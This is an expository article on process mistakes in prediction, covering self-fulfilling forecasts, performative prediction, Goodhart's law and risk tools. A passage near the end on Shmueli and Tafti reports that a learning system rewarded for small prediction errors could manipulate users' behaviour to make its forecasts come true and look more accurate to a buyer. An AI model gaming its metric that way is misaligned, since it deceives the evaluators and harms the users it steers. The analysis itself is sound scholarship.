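# Process mistakes in prediction: treating a predicted outcome as independent of how the prediction is used

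## What a process mistake is

A process mistake is treating an outcome as independent of how a prediction is used, when that use helps to produce the outcome. Predictive policing is a standard example. Since 2011, many cities in the United States have adopted computer systems that forecast where and when crime will be high, so that departments with too few officers can send them to the right places. Suppose the system marks a few streets as a hotspot for Friday night, and the department sends extra patrols there. The officers record fights and drug sales that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so the Friday figures for those streets come out high, as forecast, although people there may have behaved as they would have anyway. The department made its mistake before Friday, when it assumed that the crime figures would depend only on what happened on the streets and not also on where it sent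 its officers.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, named this error the process mistake. They write about practical predictions, which people make because they have to act and need to know what to expect. A prediction (or forecast) is a statement about something not yet observed, presented as reliable. It doesn't have to be about the future. For example, a model can predict whether a patient already has a disease.

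They define "employment", their term for using a prediction, very broadly. It includes a police captain moving patrols in response to a forecast, a newspaper printing one, and a web page showing an advertisement because a model predicts that the visitor will click. Merely coming to expect the outcome counts, as does storing the predicted value for later. A forecasting team that only publishes its forecasts is therefore already using them.

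### The four elements

King and Mertens break a self-fulfilling prediction into four elements: credibility, use, sensitivity and realisation.

A prediction has credibility when somebody treats it as reliable. Their reasons may have little to do with evidence. The forecaster may have a good reputation, everyone else may rely on the same forecast, it may be the only one available, or the workflow may simply call for one. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, describes a bedside monitor that displays a patient's predicted outcome. Staff can use the prediction in the next step of care without looking at the patterns behind it. She calls this default credibility and expects it to be common with automated tools.

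People can use a prediction once they find it credible, but it affects the outcome only if they use it in a way that the system producing the outcome responds to. For example, a crime forecast can change recorded crime if a police captain uses it to decide how many officers to put on a street. It has little effect if the captain believes it but leaves the rota alone.

Credibility, use and sensitivity are together enough to make a prediction reflexive, which means that it affects the outcome it is about. To be self-fulfilling, the predicted outcome must also occur because of how people used the prediction, which King and Mertens call realisation. Suppose a city measures crime by a survey of victims, which does not depend on how many officers are on patrol, and extra patrols drive thieves to another district. The hotspot forecast is still reflexive, but it is now self-defeating, because it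 fails as a result of the department acting on it.

Many useful predictions are self-defeating on purpose, because people make them in order to prevent the predicted outcome. Mertens gives the example of a woman who tests positive for a BRCA gene mutation, learns that she has a raised chance of breast cancer, and has both breasts removed to prevent it.

Machine-learning researchers call reflexive predictions "performative". *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces this usage to a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performativity occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That is too broad on King and Mertens's account, because a forecast about people changes nothing if nobody uses it.

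King and Mertens admit that the four elements overlap. People rely on a prediction only if they give it some credibility, and using a prediction can bring about an outcome only if the outcome responds to that use. King and Mertens therefore also offer a shorter definition, in which a self-fulfilling prediction is one whose outcome comes about because of how the prediction was used. The longer version is more practical for auditing a forecast, because people can check each element and intervene on it separately.

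### The mistake, prospective and retrospective

In its general form, a process mistake is treating features of a system as unaffected by an undertaking that in fact affects them. It need not involve a prediction. For example, a manager makes this mistake if she treats staff morale as fixed while her own reorganisation is lowering it.

In the prospective form, which concerns prediction, someone treats an outcome as merely predictable when it is sensitive to how people may use the prediction. The police department did this with its crime figures. King and Mertens find the same mistake in credit scoring, where agencies and lenders treat being a "credit risk" as a property of the borrower. A poor score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely.

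Someone makes a retrospective process mistake when they treat past outcomes as independent evidence for new predictions, although earlier predictions helped produce those outcomes. Suppose a police captain's patrols raise the crime figures in forecast hotspots. She makes this mistake if she trusts the system more because a month of its forecasts came true. Data scientists make it too if they feed those figures back into the model as independent data, which can send ever more patrols to the same streets.

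The prospective mistake often leads to the retrospective one, but people can make the second without the first. Doctors can know that they will withdraw life support from a coma patient if the prognosis is poor, and still come to trust the test more after each death.

All actions have unintended consequences, but King and Mertens point out that in these cases, oddly, the unintended consequence is the one that was forecast. Nobody in the police department set out to produce high figures on Friday, although everyone there expected them.

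### Changing the thing or changing the measurement

A system can be sensitive to a prediction in two ways. King and Mertens illustrate both with a teacher who hears that a certain pupil will succeed.

In one version, the teacher sets the pupil harder work, and the pupil learns more and earns a high mark. This is substantive sensitivity, because using the prediction has changed the pupil's performance, which is what the prediction was about. In the other version, she teaches as before but expects the pupil to do well, so she marks more generously. The mark is just as high, but the pupil's work is no better than it would have been. This is interpretive sensitivity, because only the measurement has changed.

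The scope for the interpretive kind depends on how the forecast is worded. "This pupil will succeed" leaves much to the marker's judgement, while "This pupil will answer at least 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly" leaves almost nothing to it, provided nobody disputes the answer key. The substantive kind is still possible with the more specific wording, since harder work might get the pupil to 40.

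The distinction also resolves the puzzle in the policing case. Extra patrols may well reduce the number of offences, but they can also increase crime as measured by arrests and police reports, even in the same week. Anyone who builds such a system needs to write down which quantity it forecasts, because "crime" can mean either one.

Some writers would not call the generous marking self-fulfilling. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, requires that the pupil really become able, and treats cases in which the teacher only perceives ability as confirmation bias. That distinction is reasonable for a sociologist studying how beliefs change people. It is less helpful for someone checking forecasts against records, because a record shaped by the forecast is misleading whether the forecast changed the pupil or only the marking.

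### Whether the outcome would have happened anyway

King and Mertens distinguish self-fulfilling predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. They call a prediction transformative if the outcome would not have occurred without the prediction and its use, and operative if its use brought about an outcome that would have occurred anyway by another route. For example, a prediction that a pupil will succeed is operative if its use leads her to work harder and succeed, but she would otherwise have found her own motivation and succeeded.

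They distinguish both from self-securing predictions, where the use of the prediction guarantees the outcome without producing it. For example, if the teacher is disposed to mark generously but the pupil hands in excellent work, the generosity doesn't affect the mark. The pupil would have received a high mark even if the work had been worse, but the quality of the work alone explains the mark.

An invented example in numbers may help. Suppose the system forecasts at least 20 recorded offences in an area this month.

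| Kind of prediction | Recorded, with the forecast in use | Recorded, had nobody used it | How the total came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 22 | 14 | Extra patrols record 8 offences that nobody would have reported |
| Operative | 22 | 21 | Patrols record all 22 on the spot; victims would have reported 21 of them later |
| Self-securing | 21 | 21 | Residents report 21 clear offences; a clerk expecting a hotspot would have counted enough doubtful incidents to reach 20, but had no need to |

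The department sees much the same thing in every row, because it expected at least 20 and got at least 20. The third column distinguishes the transformative row from the others, but nobody observes its values once the patrols have gone out.

Mertens argues in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021, published under the byline Mayli M.) that a prediction can be self-fulfilling even when it made no difference to the result. If a boxer dies from an opponent's blow, the blow killed him, even if his heart would have failed shortly afterwards. The argument seems right about causes. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) adds a practical reason from coma prognosis. When doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis, the patient dies whether the prognosis was wrong (transformative) or correct (operative). Someone who wanted to study only the transformative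 predictions would first have to identify them, and the deaths don't show which they were.

Biggs would again disagree. His definition requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and operative predictions do not meet that requirement.

### Merton's definition and its successors

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour that the bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false belief true. The wording echoes another sociologist, W. I. Thomas, who held that situations people define as real are real in their consequences. Merton contrasted the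 bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. He also described the retrospective mistake, without naming it, when he observed that the prophet will cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the beginning.

King and Mertens change this definition to refer to a prediction of an outcome, where Merton referred to a definition of a situation. They do not require the prediction to start out false or the outcome to depend on it, so their definition includes operative cases. They also do not require anyone to announce the prediction. By contrast, Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967), a RAND Corporation paper, covers only predictions known to some person or group able to affect the result. A program that reschedules patrols overnight based on a score no person has seen would meet King and Mertens's definition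 but not Rochberg's.

Biggs, too, has trouble with the requirement that the belief be false. He gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the belief that the crowd was violent was false before the attack. He therefore writes "false or arbitrary", where an arbitrary belief is one that could have been different and would then have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causal order, thinking that their belief reflected the facts when it produced them. This in effect makes the process mistake part of the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it stays close to Merton's examples, which all involve people who are fooled. King and Mertens reject this condition and keep the mistake separate from the prophecy so that they can use one to explain the other. Their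 approach is easier for an auditor to use, because the auditor can ask whether a forecast influenced its outcome without first finding out what everybody believed.

The newest philosophical account, Harel's (2026) *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, also involves belief. It covers only agents who come to believe a prediction derived from a theory and change their behaviour because of it. This restriction makes sense for Harel's purpose, which is to study how such reactions affect scientific theories. It would exclude most automated decisions, where software acts on a number without anyone believing the prediction.

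### Where the concept stops

A prediction can be reflexive, and even self-fulfilling, without anyone making a process mistake, as long as the people involved know how they will use it and what effect that use will have. A woman who has surgery after a BRCA test, for example, understands how the two are connected. King and Mertens argue that doctors and relatives also make no process mistake when they understand that a poor prognosis will lead to the withdrawal of life support.

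Sometimes only one party understands that the way a prediction is used can affect the outcome. A captain who wants the forecasts to look good could order extra vigilance in the hotspots while her colleagues take the resulting figures at face value. She relies on their process mistake without making one herself. The researchers in the Oak School experiment, who gave teachers invented forecasts about pupils, induced the mistake to study it.

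King and Mertens claim that a fully informed group cannot deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prediction. Once everyone accepts a statement only because acting on it will make it true, they say, it is no longer a prediction but a step towards a goal. This may be too strong. Biggs mentions British drivers, who each keep left because they expect the others to. They all know why the expectation holds, yet it is still a prediction, and they rely on it for their safety. King and Mertens could reply that drivers do not set out as a group to make it true. Mertens's later paper complicates their position, though, because it lists the expectation that acting on a prediction will fulfil it among the ordinary sources of credibility.

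Conversely, a process mistake need not produce a self-fulfilling prediction. Harel quotes a stock example from the philosophical literature in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other purposes that the glut never happens. If the economist assumed that the announcement would not affect the harvest, that was a process mistake, and it led to a wrong forecast. King and Mertens think reflexivity ordinarily makes a forecast less likely to come true.

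King and Mertens describe the prospective mistake as treating an outcome as "largely" imperturbable, but they give no threshold for how much influence a forecast must have. Rochberg drew a rough line at significant influence, which excludes a forecast that shifts a vote or two in a national election. No general figure could settle the question, because two votes are negligible in a national election but may decide a parish one. The sensible test is whether the forecast's own effect is large enough that someone who knew about it would make a different decision.

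## How it differs from ordinary forecasting error

Forecasters usually split the error in a prediction into bias, variance and noise. In doing so, they assume that the outcome arises in the same way whether or not anyone uses the prediction. In a process mistake, that assumption is false, so collecting more data or fitting past data more closely may not help.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as a driver's risk score, from the facts available about each case. The outcome equals the true average for cases of that kind plus a random element. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, give the usual formula:

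expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variance of the random element, which no model can predict from the available facts. Bias is the true average minus the method's average prediction over many training samples. It remains even with unlimited data, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another, and it shrinks as the samples get larger.

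The formula holds only if the true average and the noise stay the same between training and use, which Shmueli and Tafti call an assumption of continuity. The standard test of a model relies on the same assumption. Data scientists set aside a random part of their data, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions on the part they held back. If all the data come from before anyone acted on the model's predictions, this test can't show what will happen once people do. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the theory of machine learning also assumed continuity until recently.

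When people act on a prediction, each action they might take has its own average outcome, so there is no single true average to estimate. A forecaster can know one of these averages exactly and still be wrong about what happens, because people may take a different action.

### A worked example

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, model a forecaster whose client reacts to the forecast, such as a central bank whose staff predict inflation before it sets interest rates. In their model, inflation is

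y = s + a + noise

where s is the average inflation to expect if the bank does nothing, and a is the effect of the bank's action. Let s be 4 percent. The bank is aiming at 2 percent, and it responds to a forecast f by trying to close half the gap:

a = -0.5(f - 2)

The staff know s exactly and announce an inflation forecast of 4. The bank sees a gap of 2 points and takes action that lowers inflation by 1 point, so inflation averages 3. The forecast is 1 point too high on average, although the staff made no error about s.

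The miss is easier to understand in two parts:

y - f = (s - f) + a + noise

Better knowledge of the economy narrows the gap between s and f, but that gap is already zero here. The average error comes entirely from a, which the staff left out.

Suppose the response has the opposite sign, so that a = +0.5(f - 2). A central bank would not respond this way, but a lender might, by charging more whenever the forecast default rate is above 2 percent. If s = 4 is the percentage of borrowers who would default at the ordinary interest rate, a forecast of 4 raises the average default rate by 1 point, to 5 percent. The error is the same size as before, but the forecast is now too low. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect, in which a bank's model underestimates the risk of default.

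The lender's response can also hide an error about s. A forecaster who believes that s is 6 when it is 4 will announce 6. The lender's response then adds 2 points to the default rate, so 6 percent of borrowers default on average and the forecast is right on average despite the error.

### What more data can do

Suppose next that the forecaster does not know s, and estimates it by averaging past years in which s was also 4 and nobody took any action. The forecaster announces the estimate, and the noise has a variance of 1. The expected squared error is then:

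| Past years | Nobody reacts | Bank reacts against the forecast | Lender reacts in its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 2.45 | 2.05 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If nobody reacts, more data reduce the error to 1, the noise alone. If the bank or the lender reacts, the one-point miss remains, so the error never falls below 2.

A poor estimate of s also matters more in some columns than in others. When the staff overestimate s, the bank cuts inflation by more, which moves the outcome further from the forecast. When the lender's forecaster overestimates s, the default rate rises towards the forecast, which hides part of the error. With n past years of data, estimation error adds 1/n to the expected squared error if nobody reacts, 2.25/n with the bank and 0.25/n with the lender.

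More data can help with a process mistake if the forecaster also knows something about how people will respond. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that a forecaster can fully correct for a perfectly foreseeable response. In this example, a forecaster who knew s and the response would announce 3⅓ to the bank or 6 to the lender, and one who knew only the response could get back to the errors in the "Nobody reacts" column. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives a more general result for models that sort cases into two classes. If using the model shifts the probability of each class in a certain linear way, any family of models that can learn the ordinary task can also learn the shifted one from pre-deployment data alone.

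Partial knowledge of the response solves only part of the problem. Suppose the staff know s but not how strongly the bank will react: it may close a quarter of the gap or three quarters, with equal probability. After a forecast of 4, the effect of the bank's action is either -0.5 or -1.5, and this uncertainty raises the expected squared error from 2 to 2.25. After a forecast of 2, the bank would do nothing in either case, so the response would add no uncertainty. The amount of unpredictable variation therefore depends on the forecast, whereas in the usual formula it does not.

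*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem without assuming any particular form of response. When a model's predictions affect the whole population, its error depends on two unknowns: the population's original data and how the population responds. The paper also considers a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco, retrains it on their data, and wants to know how well it will work elsewhere. The paper's upper limit on the excess error shrinks to zero as the sample grows only if the number of drivers who react grows more slowly than the sample. If one driver in ten always changes route, the limit does not shrink to zero however many drivers the company adds.

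This doesn't prove that the error itself remains, because the actual error may be well below the upper limit. The worst case behind some of their other results is still a useful warning. In it, drivers in San Francisco do what the app predicts, while drivers in the wider Bay Area do the opposite. The company's predictions would then fit its test data extremely well but be poor everywhere else.

### Three outcomes that people call "the outcome"

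In the central bank example, someone who asks whether the forecast was right could be asking about any of three outcomes. The first is what happens if nobody uses the forecast. The second is what happens if people act as they did in the period the data come from. The third is what happens if people use the forecast as planned.

So far the past data have come from years when the bank did nothing, so the first two are equal. Suppose instead that the bank used to follow a fixed routine that lowered inflation by 1.5 points whenever the economy looked like this. It now plans to drop the routine and respond to forecasts by the half-the-gap rule.

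| Situation | Effect of the bank's action | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the forecast, and the bank does nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Past practice | -1.5 | 2.5 |
| Planned use, after a forecast of 4 | -1 | 3 |
| Planned use, after a forecast of 2.5 | -0.25 | 3.75 |

A model that fits the records perfectly will predict inflation of 2.5 percent. That is accurate given how the bank acted in the past, and the model would pass any test on data from those years. But when the bank sees this forecast, it does very little, and inflation averages 3.75 percent. The forecast was low because the bank used to act firmly, and the bank then takes the low forecast as a reason not to act firmly.

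Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a medical case with the same structure, based on a study from Pittsburgh. A model predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. It predicts a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. This was accurate when doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care and they did well as a result. If doctors now admitted only patients with high predicted risk, they would send the asthma patients home, where more of them would die.

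Their other case concerns unemployment. Swiss records show that employment services were less likely to assign high-risk workers to the most effective training programmes, although these workers stood to gain the most. A model trained on such records can correctly predict that these workers will stay unemployed for a long time. If caseworkers respond by giving the training places to others, the prediction will probably stay accurate. The model would then be right about both past practice and the planned use, but misleading about what these workers could have achieved with good training. Such a forecast may not help someone choose between actions, so Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen under each one.

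Forecasting the outcome without a response is still legitimate, as long as everyone knows that the forecast assumes none. Economists call a forecast conditional if it assumes a particular action, and unconditional if it allows for the decision maker's expected response. The staff's forecast of 4 is sound as a conditional forecast that assumes the bank does nothing. They make a process mistake only if they, or the people who rely on them, take it as a forecast of what inflation will actually be.

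It can be hard to tell whether a forecast is purely conditional. Federal Reserve staff prepare inflation forecasts known as the Greenbook (now the Tealbook), which many economists read as conditional on an assumed path of interest rates. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point out that the staff use judgement both to choose the path and to adjust the final figures. If those adjustments allow for how the policy committee will react, the forecasts are no longer purely conditional. This complicates the standard tests of whether forecasters are rational, because they compare the forecast with the inflation that followed.

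### Drift, the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

A model can also go wrong because the world changes for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose a landslide diverts a stream that fed a river, and a model trained on earlier data starts to overpredict the river's level. Walkers use the forecasts to decide whether to cross, but their decisions don't affect the water. This is outside drift with no process mistake, and the remedy is to collect new data.

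Most real cases are mixtures. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as

(1 - α) × data that respond to the model + α × data that do not

where α is a share between 0 and 1, which can change over time. At α = 0, only the model can shift the data. At α = 1, every change has an outside cause, such as the seasons, the market or a change of policy.

Outside drift and the effect of a forecast can also cancel each other out. Suppose the staff announce 4 as before, the bank takes its action, which lowers inflation by 1 point, and a rise in oil prices then moves s from 4 to 5. Inflation averages 4, so the forecast shows no error even though the staff missed both the oil price rise and the bank's response. If s had fallen to 3 instead, inflation would have averaged 2 and the forecast would have missed by 2 points, only one of which came from the drift.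 The size of a miss therefore doesn't show how much of it came from the forecast's own use.

The Lucas critique is closer to the process mistake. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data are unreliable guides to a new policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. The classic case is the Phillips curve, a relationship in past data between higher inflation and lower unemployment. Suppose each extra percentage point of inflation has gone with half a point less unemployment. Economists advising a government predict that raising inflation by 2 points will lower unemployment by 1 point. The government adopts the policy, but workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, so unemployment hardly falls.

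These economists took the government's action into account, since they were forecasting its effect, but they wrongly assumed that the old relationship would survive it. The central bank's staff made the opposite error. They forgot to include the action, although in their case an action of a given size always has the same effect on inflation.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, when a call centre starts paying staff by the number of calls they answer, they begin to cut calls short. The number of calls goes up but no longer indicates good service. Nobody made a forecast or relied on an estimated relationship, and nothing outside the call centre changed.

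Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example in which Goodhart's law applies to a prediction. A family learns that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a pupil's success, and buys more books. If the books stay on the shelf, the pupil's predicted success rises without her work improving. They contrast this with a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. The drivers are not trying to manipulate anything, and travel time is still a good measure of how long a journey takes. If the app's designers assumed that its recommendations would not affect traffic, they made a process mistake even though Goodhart's law does not apply. The Lucas critique does not apply either, provided that a given amount of traffic still causes the same delay.

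The boundaries are less clear under King and Mertens's general definition, which goes beyond predictions. By that definition, the government made a process mistake when it treated the Phillips curve as unaffected by its own policy. So did the call centre's managers, if they kept trusting the number of calls. The prospective form, which concerns only the use of a prediction, is more useful for auditing a forecast because it directs attention to what people do with the forecast.

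### When the predictor pushes the outcome

Shmueli and Tafti describe a fictitious internet platform that, unlike the people who changed the outcome in the examples so far, is trying to make its predictions come true. The platform wants to sell predictions of driver risk to an insurance company, and the two agree to measure risk by how much drivers use the platform's app while driving. The platform predicts what a sample of drivers' usage will be in seven days' time and gives the insurer the predictions. During the week, it sends each driver more or fewer notifications to move their usage towards the prediction. The insurer then compares the predictions with the outcomes and decides whether to buy.

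Shmueli and Tafti extend the usual formula to cover this:

expected squared error = noise under the push + (average effect of the push + bias)² + variance

The prediction's influence on drivers can lower the error by making their behaviour more uniform, which reduces the noise, or by moving the average outcome towards the prediction, which offsets the bias. The average effect reduces the squared bias term if it has the opposite sign to the bias and is less than twice its size.

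Suppose drivers of a certain kind would use the app for 10 minutes a day, but the model predicts 13, so the bias is -3. Suppose also that the noise is 4 and the training sample is so large that the variance is close to zero. Without notifications, the expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. If notifications add 3 minutes of use, the error falls to 4. If they also make drivers more alike, reducing the noise to 1, the error falls to 1. If they instead add 7 minutes and leave the noise at 4, the error rises to 4 + 16 = 20. With an unbiased model, any change in average use would add to the error, so notifications would help only if they reduced the noise by more than that amount.

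The extended formula also covers the central bank. The staff's forecast has no bias as an estimate of s, the bank's action has an average effect of -1, and the noise is 1. The expected error is therefore 1 + (-1 + 0)² = 2, as before. A larger training sample still changes only the variance term, so it doesn't reduce the error caused by the bank's action.

The formula leaves the variance term unchanged, which is exact only if the push does not depend on the platform's particular training sample. In the driver scenario it does, because the platform pushes people towards whatever its model predicted. In the lender example, where the outcome moved halfway towards each forecast, estimation error contributed only a quarter as much as it otherwise would. Such a reduction would explain how behaviour modification can mask a model's high variance as well as its bias, as Shmueli and Tafti say it can.

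Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related distinction between learning and steering. They split the error of a model in use into its error on data from current conditions and the change in error caused by deploying it. In the lending example, a forecast of 6 has an expected squared error of 5 under current conditions, where 4 percent of borrowers default. Once the lender acts on the forecast, the error is 1, so steering has reduced it by 4, although the forecaster knows no more about borrowers than before. Shmueli and Tafti note that drift from outside causes usually makes predictions worse, whereas a platform that pushes people towards its predictions makes those predictions look better.

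The platform in their scenario may not be making a process mistake, because it may know that it is pushing the drivers. The insurer makes one if it assumes the drivers' behaviour is independent of the predictions. It sees an error of 1, buys the scores, and applies them to drivers whom nobody is pushing, where the error is 13. It can't calculate the error of 13 from the error of 1 without knowing the bias, the effect of the push and how much the noise changed.

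Shmueli and Tafti argue that a platform could change users' behavior to fit its predictions without any intention to deceive. Engineers who only want better predictions might set up a system that learns by trial and error and reward it for small prediction errors. The system could then reduce those errors by changing what users do. Shmueli and Tafti do not claim to have caught a platform doing this.

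## Why forecasters and users make the mistake

The insurer in Shmueli and Tafti's scenario sees the predictions and the outcomes, but not the notifications that connect them. Many forecasters and users also see only part of what happens, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Others see all of it and still make the mistake because of what they expect a forecast to do.

### Separating forecasters from users

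King and Mertens recommend that forecasters and users work closely together, with somebody responsible for watching the whole system. They complain that management advice is often the opposite, and cite a 2012 *Harvard Business Review* article advising companies to "separate the statistics experts and software developers from the managers" who use the results.

The article describes a large industrial company that had kept labour costs low. This left it short of workers in some places, which led to high overtime bills and poor service. A small group of analysts and programmers built models to forecast how many workers would be available, based on holidays, absences and the work rules in labour contracts. The models used millions of data points on thousands of employees. Managers saw only a simple display of projected staffing needs and "necessary actions".

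King and Mertens don't show that these forecasts changed anyone's attendance, but such forecasts could. Suppose the display shows that a site will be ten workers short next week. The manager cancels leave and orders overtime, and so many tired employees call in sick that the site is ten short anyway. The analysts see an accurate forecast and a site with high absenteeism, but they don't know about the cancelled leave. The manager knows about the leave, but not that the model uses absence records or that its forecast was based on leave going ahead as usual. Neither has enough information to notice the mistake alone.

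The separation is useful because few managers could work with millions of data points. The analysts could keep the simple display and still ask what managers do after looking at it.

### What the statistical frame leaves out

The standard test of a model assumes that using it will not change how outcomes arise. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why this assumption is easy to overlook. A data scientist first decides how to represent the cases and which outcome to predict, then judges the algorithm only by how well its outputs match the recorded outcomes. People rarely revisit the initial choices, even though they often made them by accident, based on what data they could get.

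Training in computer science reinforces the habit, because programmers value code they can reuse anywhere. Machine-learning software therefore groups problems by type of task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee can all be the same task, sorting cases into two classes. The task does not include how the judge, lender or employer will use the prediction.

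Selbst and colleagues apply this to the tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial. A developer might guarantee that a tool's thresholds will keep racial disparities within a certain limit, but judges don't follow the recommendations consistently. If the tool recommends detention for 30 percent of defendants in each of two groups, its recommendations show no disparity. But if judges then release half of those defendants in one group and only a fifth in the other, they detain 15 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second. The guarantee fails because the developer didn't account for the judges' decisions. Leaving out those decisions can also make a forecast of reoffending wrong, if detention affects whether people reoffend.

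### The ripple effect trap

Selbst and colleagues describe a related error, the ripple effect trap, which means failing to understand how adding a technology to a social system changes the behaviour and values already there. Without risk scores, a judge hears a probation officer's recommendation and forms her own view of whether the defendant will appear in court. Once she has a score, she may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because she dislikes a private company's influence on her court. Her reaction may also change after she has seen several hundred scores.

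A risk score can change what a court is trying to achieve. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven rationales for punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and incapacitation (keeping dangerous people locked up). Courts that use risk scores in sentencing may give incapacitation more weight simply because it is the aim with a number attached.

The ripple effect trap is in some ways broader than the process mistake. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the machines and interpret the results. Someone who failed to foresee this would have fallen into the trap without misjudging any forecast. But the process mistake does not require new technology, since a police captain can make it when she sends patrols to a street on a hunch.

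The two overlap when people's reactions to a new forecasting tool affect the outcome it forecasts. Selbst and colleagues give anyone auditing forecasts a useful warning that judges' responses in the first month may be a poor guide to their responses in the third year.

### Treating the outcome as settled

People ask for forecasts so that they can plan. As King and Mertens put it, relying on a prediction lets someone treat an uncertain outcome as a given. A family that hears rain is likely on Saturday moves its picnic indoors. This is harmless because the rain doesn't depend on the picnic, but treating the outcome as a given causes trouble when it depends on the plan. The forecaster wants to find out what is likely, and the user wants to prepare for it. Neither is trying to bring it about, so neither has an obvious reason to ask whether they are doing so.

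The Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968, shows how a forecast can encourage this mistake. The researchers gave the children in an elementary school an intelligence test, disguised as a test that could predict intellectual "blooming". They picked about 20 percent of the children at random and told the teachers that these children would make remarkable gains over the next eight months. When they retested the children eight months later, those they had picked had gained significantly more than the others.

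The proposed explanation was that the teachers' expectations changed how they treated the children. If that is right, the teachers took each child's progress to be a trait that a test had revealed, when it depended partly on their own teaching. They were present at every lesson, so they had information about how they were using the forecast. But once they believed that the gains were coming anyway, they had little reason to ask what would cause them.

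### Past decisions that look like facts about people

Zezulka and Genin describe a cause they call statistical fatalism, which means presenting outcomes as inevitable when past policies helped to produce them. In their unemployment case, a caseworker who sees only the forecast may conclude that high-risk workers are simply hard to help, when they seldom got the best training.

Past decisions can even turn an irrelevant characteristic into a good predictor. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, imagine judges who once wrongly believed that men were more likely to reoffend than women in similar circumstances, and who therefore sent more of them to prison. The following invented figures show what could happen if prison itself makes people more likely to reoffend:

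| | Sent to prison | Reoffend after prison | Reoffend without prison | Reoffend overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Women | 30% | 40% | 20% | 26% |

Decades later, a developer finds that men reoffend more often and builds this into a risk tool. The pattern is real, and more records from the same courts would confirm it. But men and women who received the same sentence reoffended equally often, so the whole difference comes from the judges' false belief. A developer with enough detailed data could in principle discover this by making that comparison, but has no reason to make it if they assume the pattern is a fact about men.

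Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a proof of concept and do not claim to have found a real case. They cite studies that found more reoffending among defendants who went to prison than among similar defendants who did not, and others that found a similar effect even for short pretrial detention. For a risk score to be self-fulfilling in this way, it must also influence the sentence.

### Complexity and borrowed authority

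People often most want forecasts about the things they understand least. King and Mertens argue that complexity makes the mistake easier to make, especially when people may use a prediction in many ways that nobody fully anticipated. Machine learning adds to the problem because it is good at finding patterns without identifying their causes. A team can make its forecasts more accurate without learning why the outcomes occur, and so without learning whether the forecasts are among the causes.

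Sarewitz and Pielke (1999), in *Prediction in science and policy*, suggest that people trust forecasts of complex systems because of the earlier success of prediction in physics. Physicists use predictions to test theories about things that behave the same way everywhere, such as the motion that determines the date of an eclipse. The success of those predictions gave scientific prediction its authority. More recently, scientists have used large data sets and computer models to forecast particular events in complex systems, such as which flood plain will flood and on what day. Sarewitz and Pielke argue that nobody had rigorously assessed how much these newer forecasts help society. Even so, by 1998 Congress had given more than $13 billion to a research programme whose overarching aim was to predict climate change as a basis for policy.

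Many of their examples are natural hazards, and a forecast can change the damage these cause. A town that sees a forecast of heavy earthquake losses may strengthen its buildings and lose much less. Natural hazards still seem safe from process mistakes because the earthquake itself doesn't respond to the forecast. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency was leading work on models of the consequences of disasters as well as their size. It planned to model how well communities had prepared, so it seems to have understood that losses depend on how people respond. The mistake is more likely among people who see only the predicted loss and treat it as being as fixed as the date of an eclipse.

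### Who answers for the outcome

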